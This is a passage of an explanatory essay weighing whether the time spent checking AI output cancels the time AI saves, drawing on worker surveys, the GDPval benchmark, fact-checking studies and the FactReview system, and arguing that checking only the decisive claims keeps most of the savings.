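Some surveys suggest that checking AI output can use up the time AI saves. The software company Foxit surveyed 1,000 office workers and 400 executives about work with documents. Once the time spent checking AI output was subtracted, executives gained 16 minutes a week and other users lost 14 (Williams, 2026, *AI productivity gains erased by document verification*).

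Other surveys found a smaller loss. Quartz's *AI mistakes limit time savings, Workday finds* reports that employees spend about 37% of the time AI saves them correcting and rewriting its output. *The Secret Overhead of the AI Boom* describes a survey of 6,000 workers who saved 11 hours a week but spent more than six of them checking, correcting and rewriting prompts.

Foxit and Workday both sell software, and all three surveys rely at least partly on people's own estimates, which can be far off. Lijo notes that programmers in a METR study misjudged their own change in speed by about 40 percentage points.

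*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models from OpenAI and other companies with experts on tasks from 44 occupations. An average task took an expert 404 minutes, and GPT-5 was 90 times faster. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review a draft. When the expert reviewed every draft and redid the work if it wasn't good enough, the speedup fell to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. With the older GPT-4o, trying the model first made the expert slower than working alone.

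Better models reduce how much work experts have to redo, but they don't by themselves make reviewing faster. Lijo calculates that if review takes 109 minutes, even an instant, flawless model would be at most 3.7 times faster than the expert. The objection is therefore largely right about checking everything.

Checking only the decisive claims takes much less time than checking them all. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people fact-checked an article with a set of software tools and took about four minutes per verdict. Claims in deep-research reports can be much harder to check. Huang and colleagues found that a single claim can take hours, although the average in their study was about 25 minutes. At that average, 100 claims would take about 42 hours and five would take about two. Checking another 20 simple claims at four minutes each would add 80 minutes. If comparing the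 products by hand would have taken three working days, a buyer who makes these 25 checks still saves most of that time.

A proof of concept takes longer, but most of that time would be needed even without AI. Someone who had compared the products by reading every manual would still need to run the chosen one.

Skipping checks saves time only if mistakes are quick to fix. Lijo reanalyzes an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who used GPT-4 with some training took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those who worked without it. By Lijo's calculation, using the model saved time only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, and undoing a wrong software purchase usually takes far longer.

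AI can also speed up the checking. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a scientific paper's claims against other papers and, where possible, by running the paper's code. It prioritizes the central claims and repeats expensive training runs only for those. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers who used its reports found 9.4 problems per paper, compared with 5.6 for reviewers working alone, and took 74% less time. However, the system marked 6.8% of flawed or doubtful claims as supported, so a buyer using a similar tool would still need to check the decisive claims personally.
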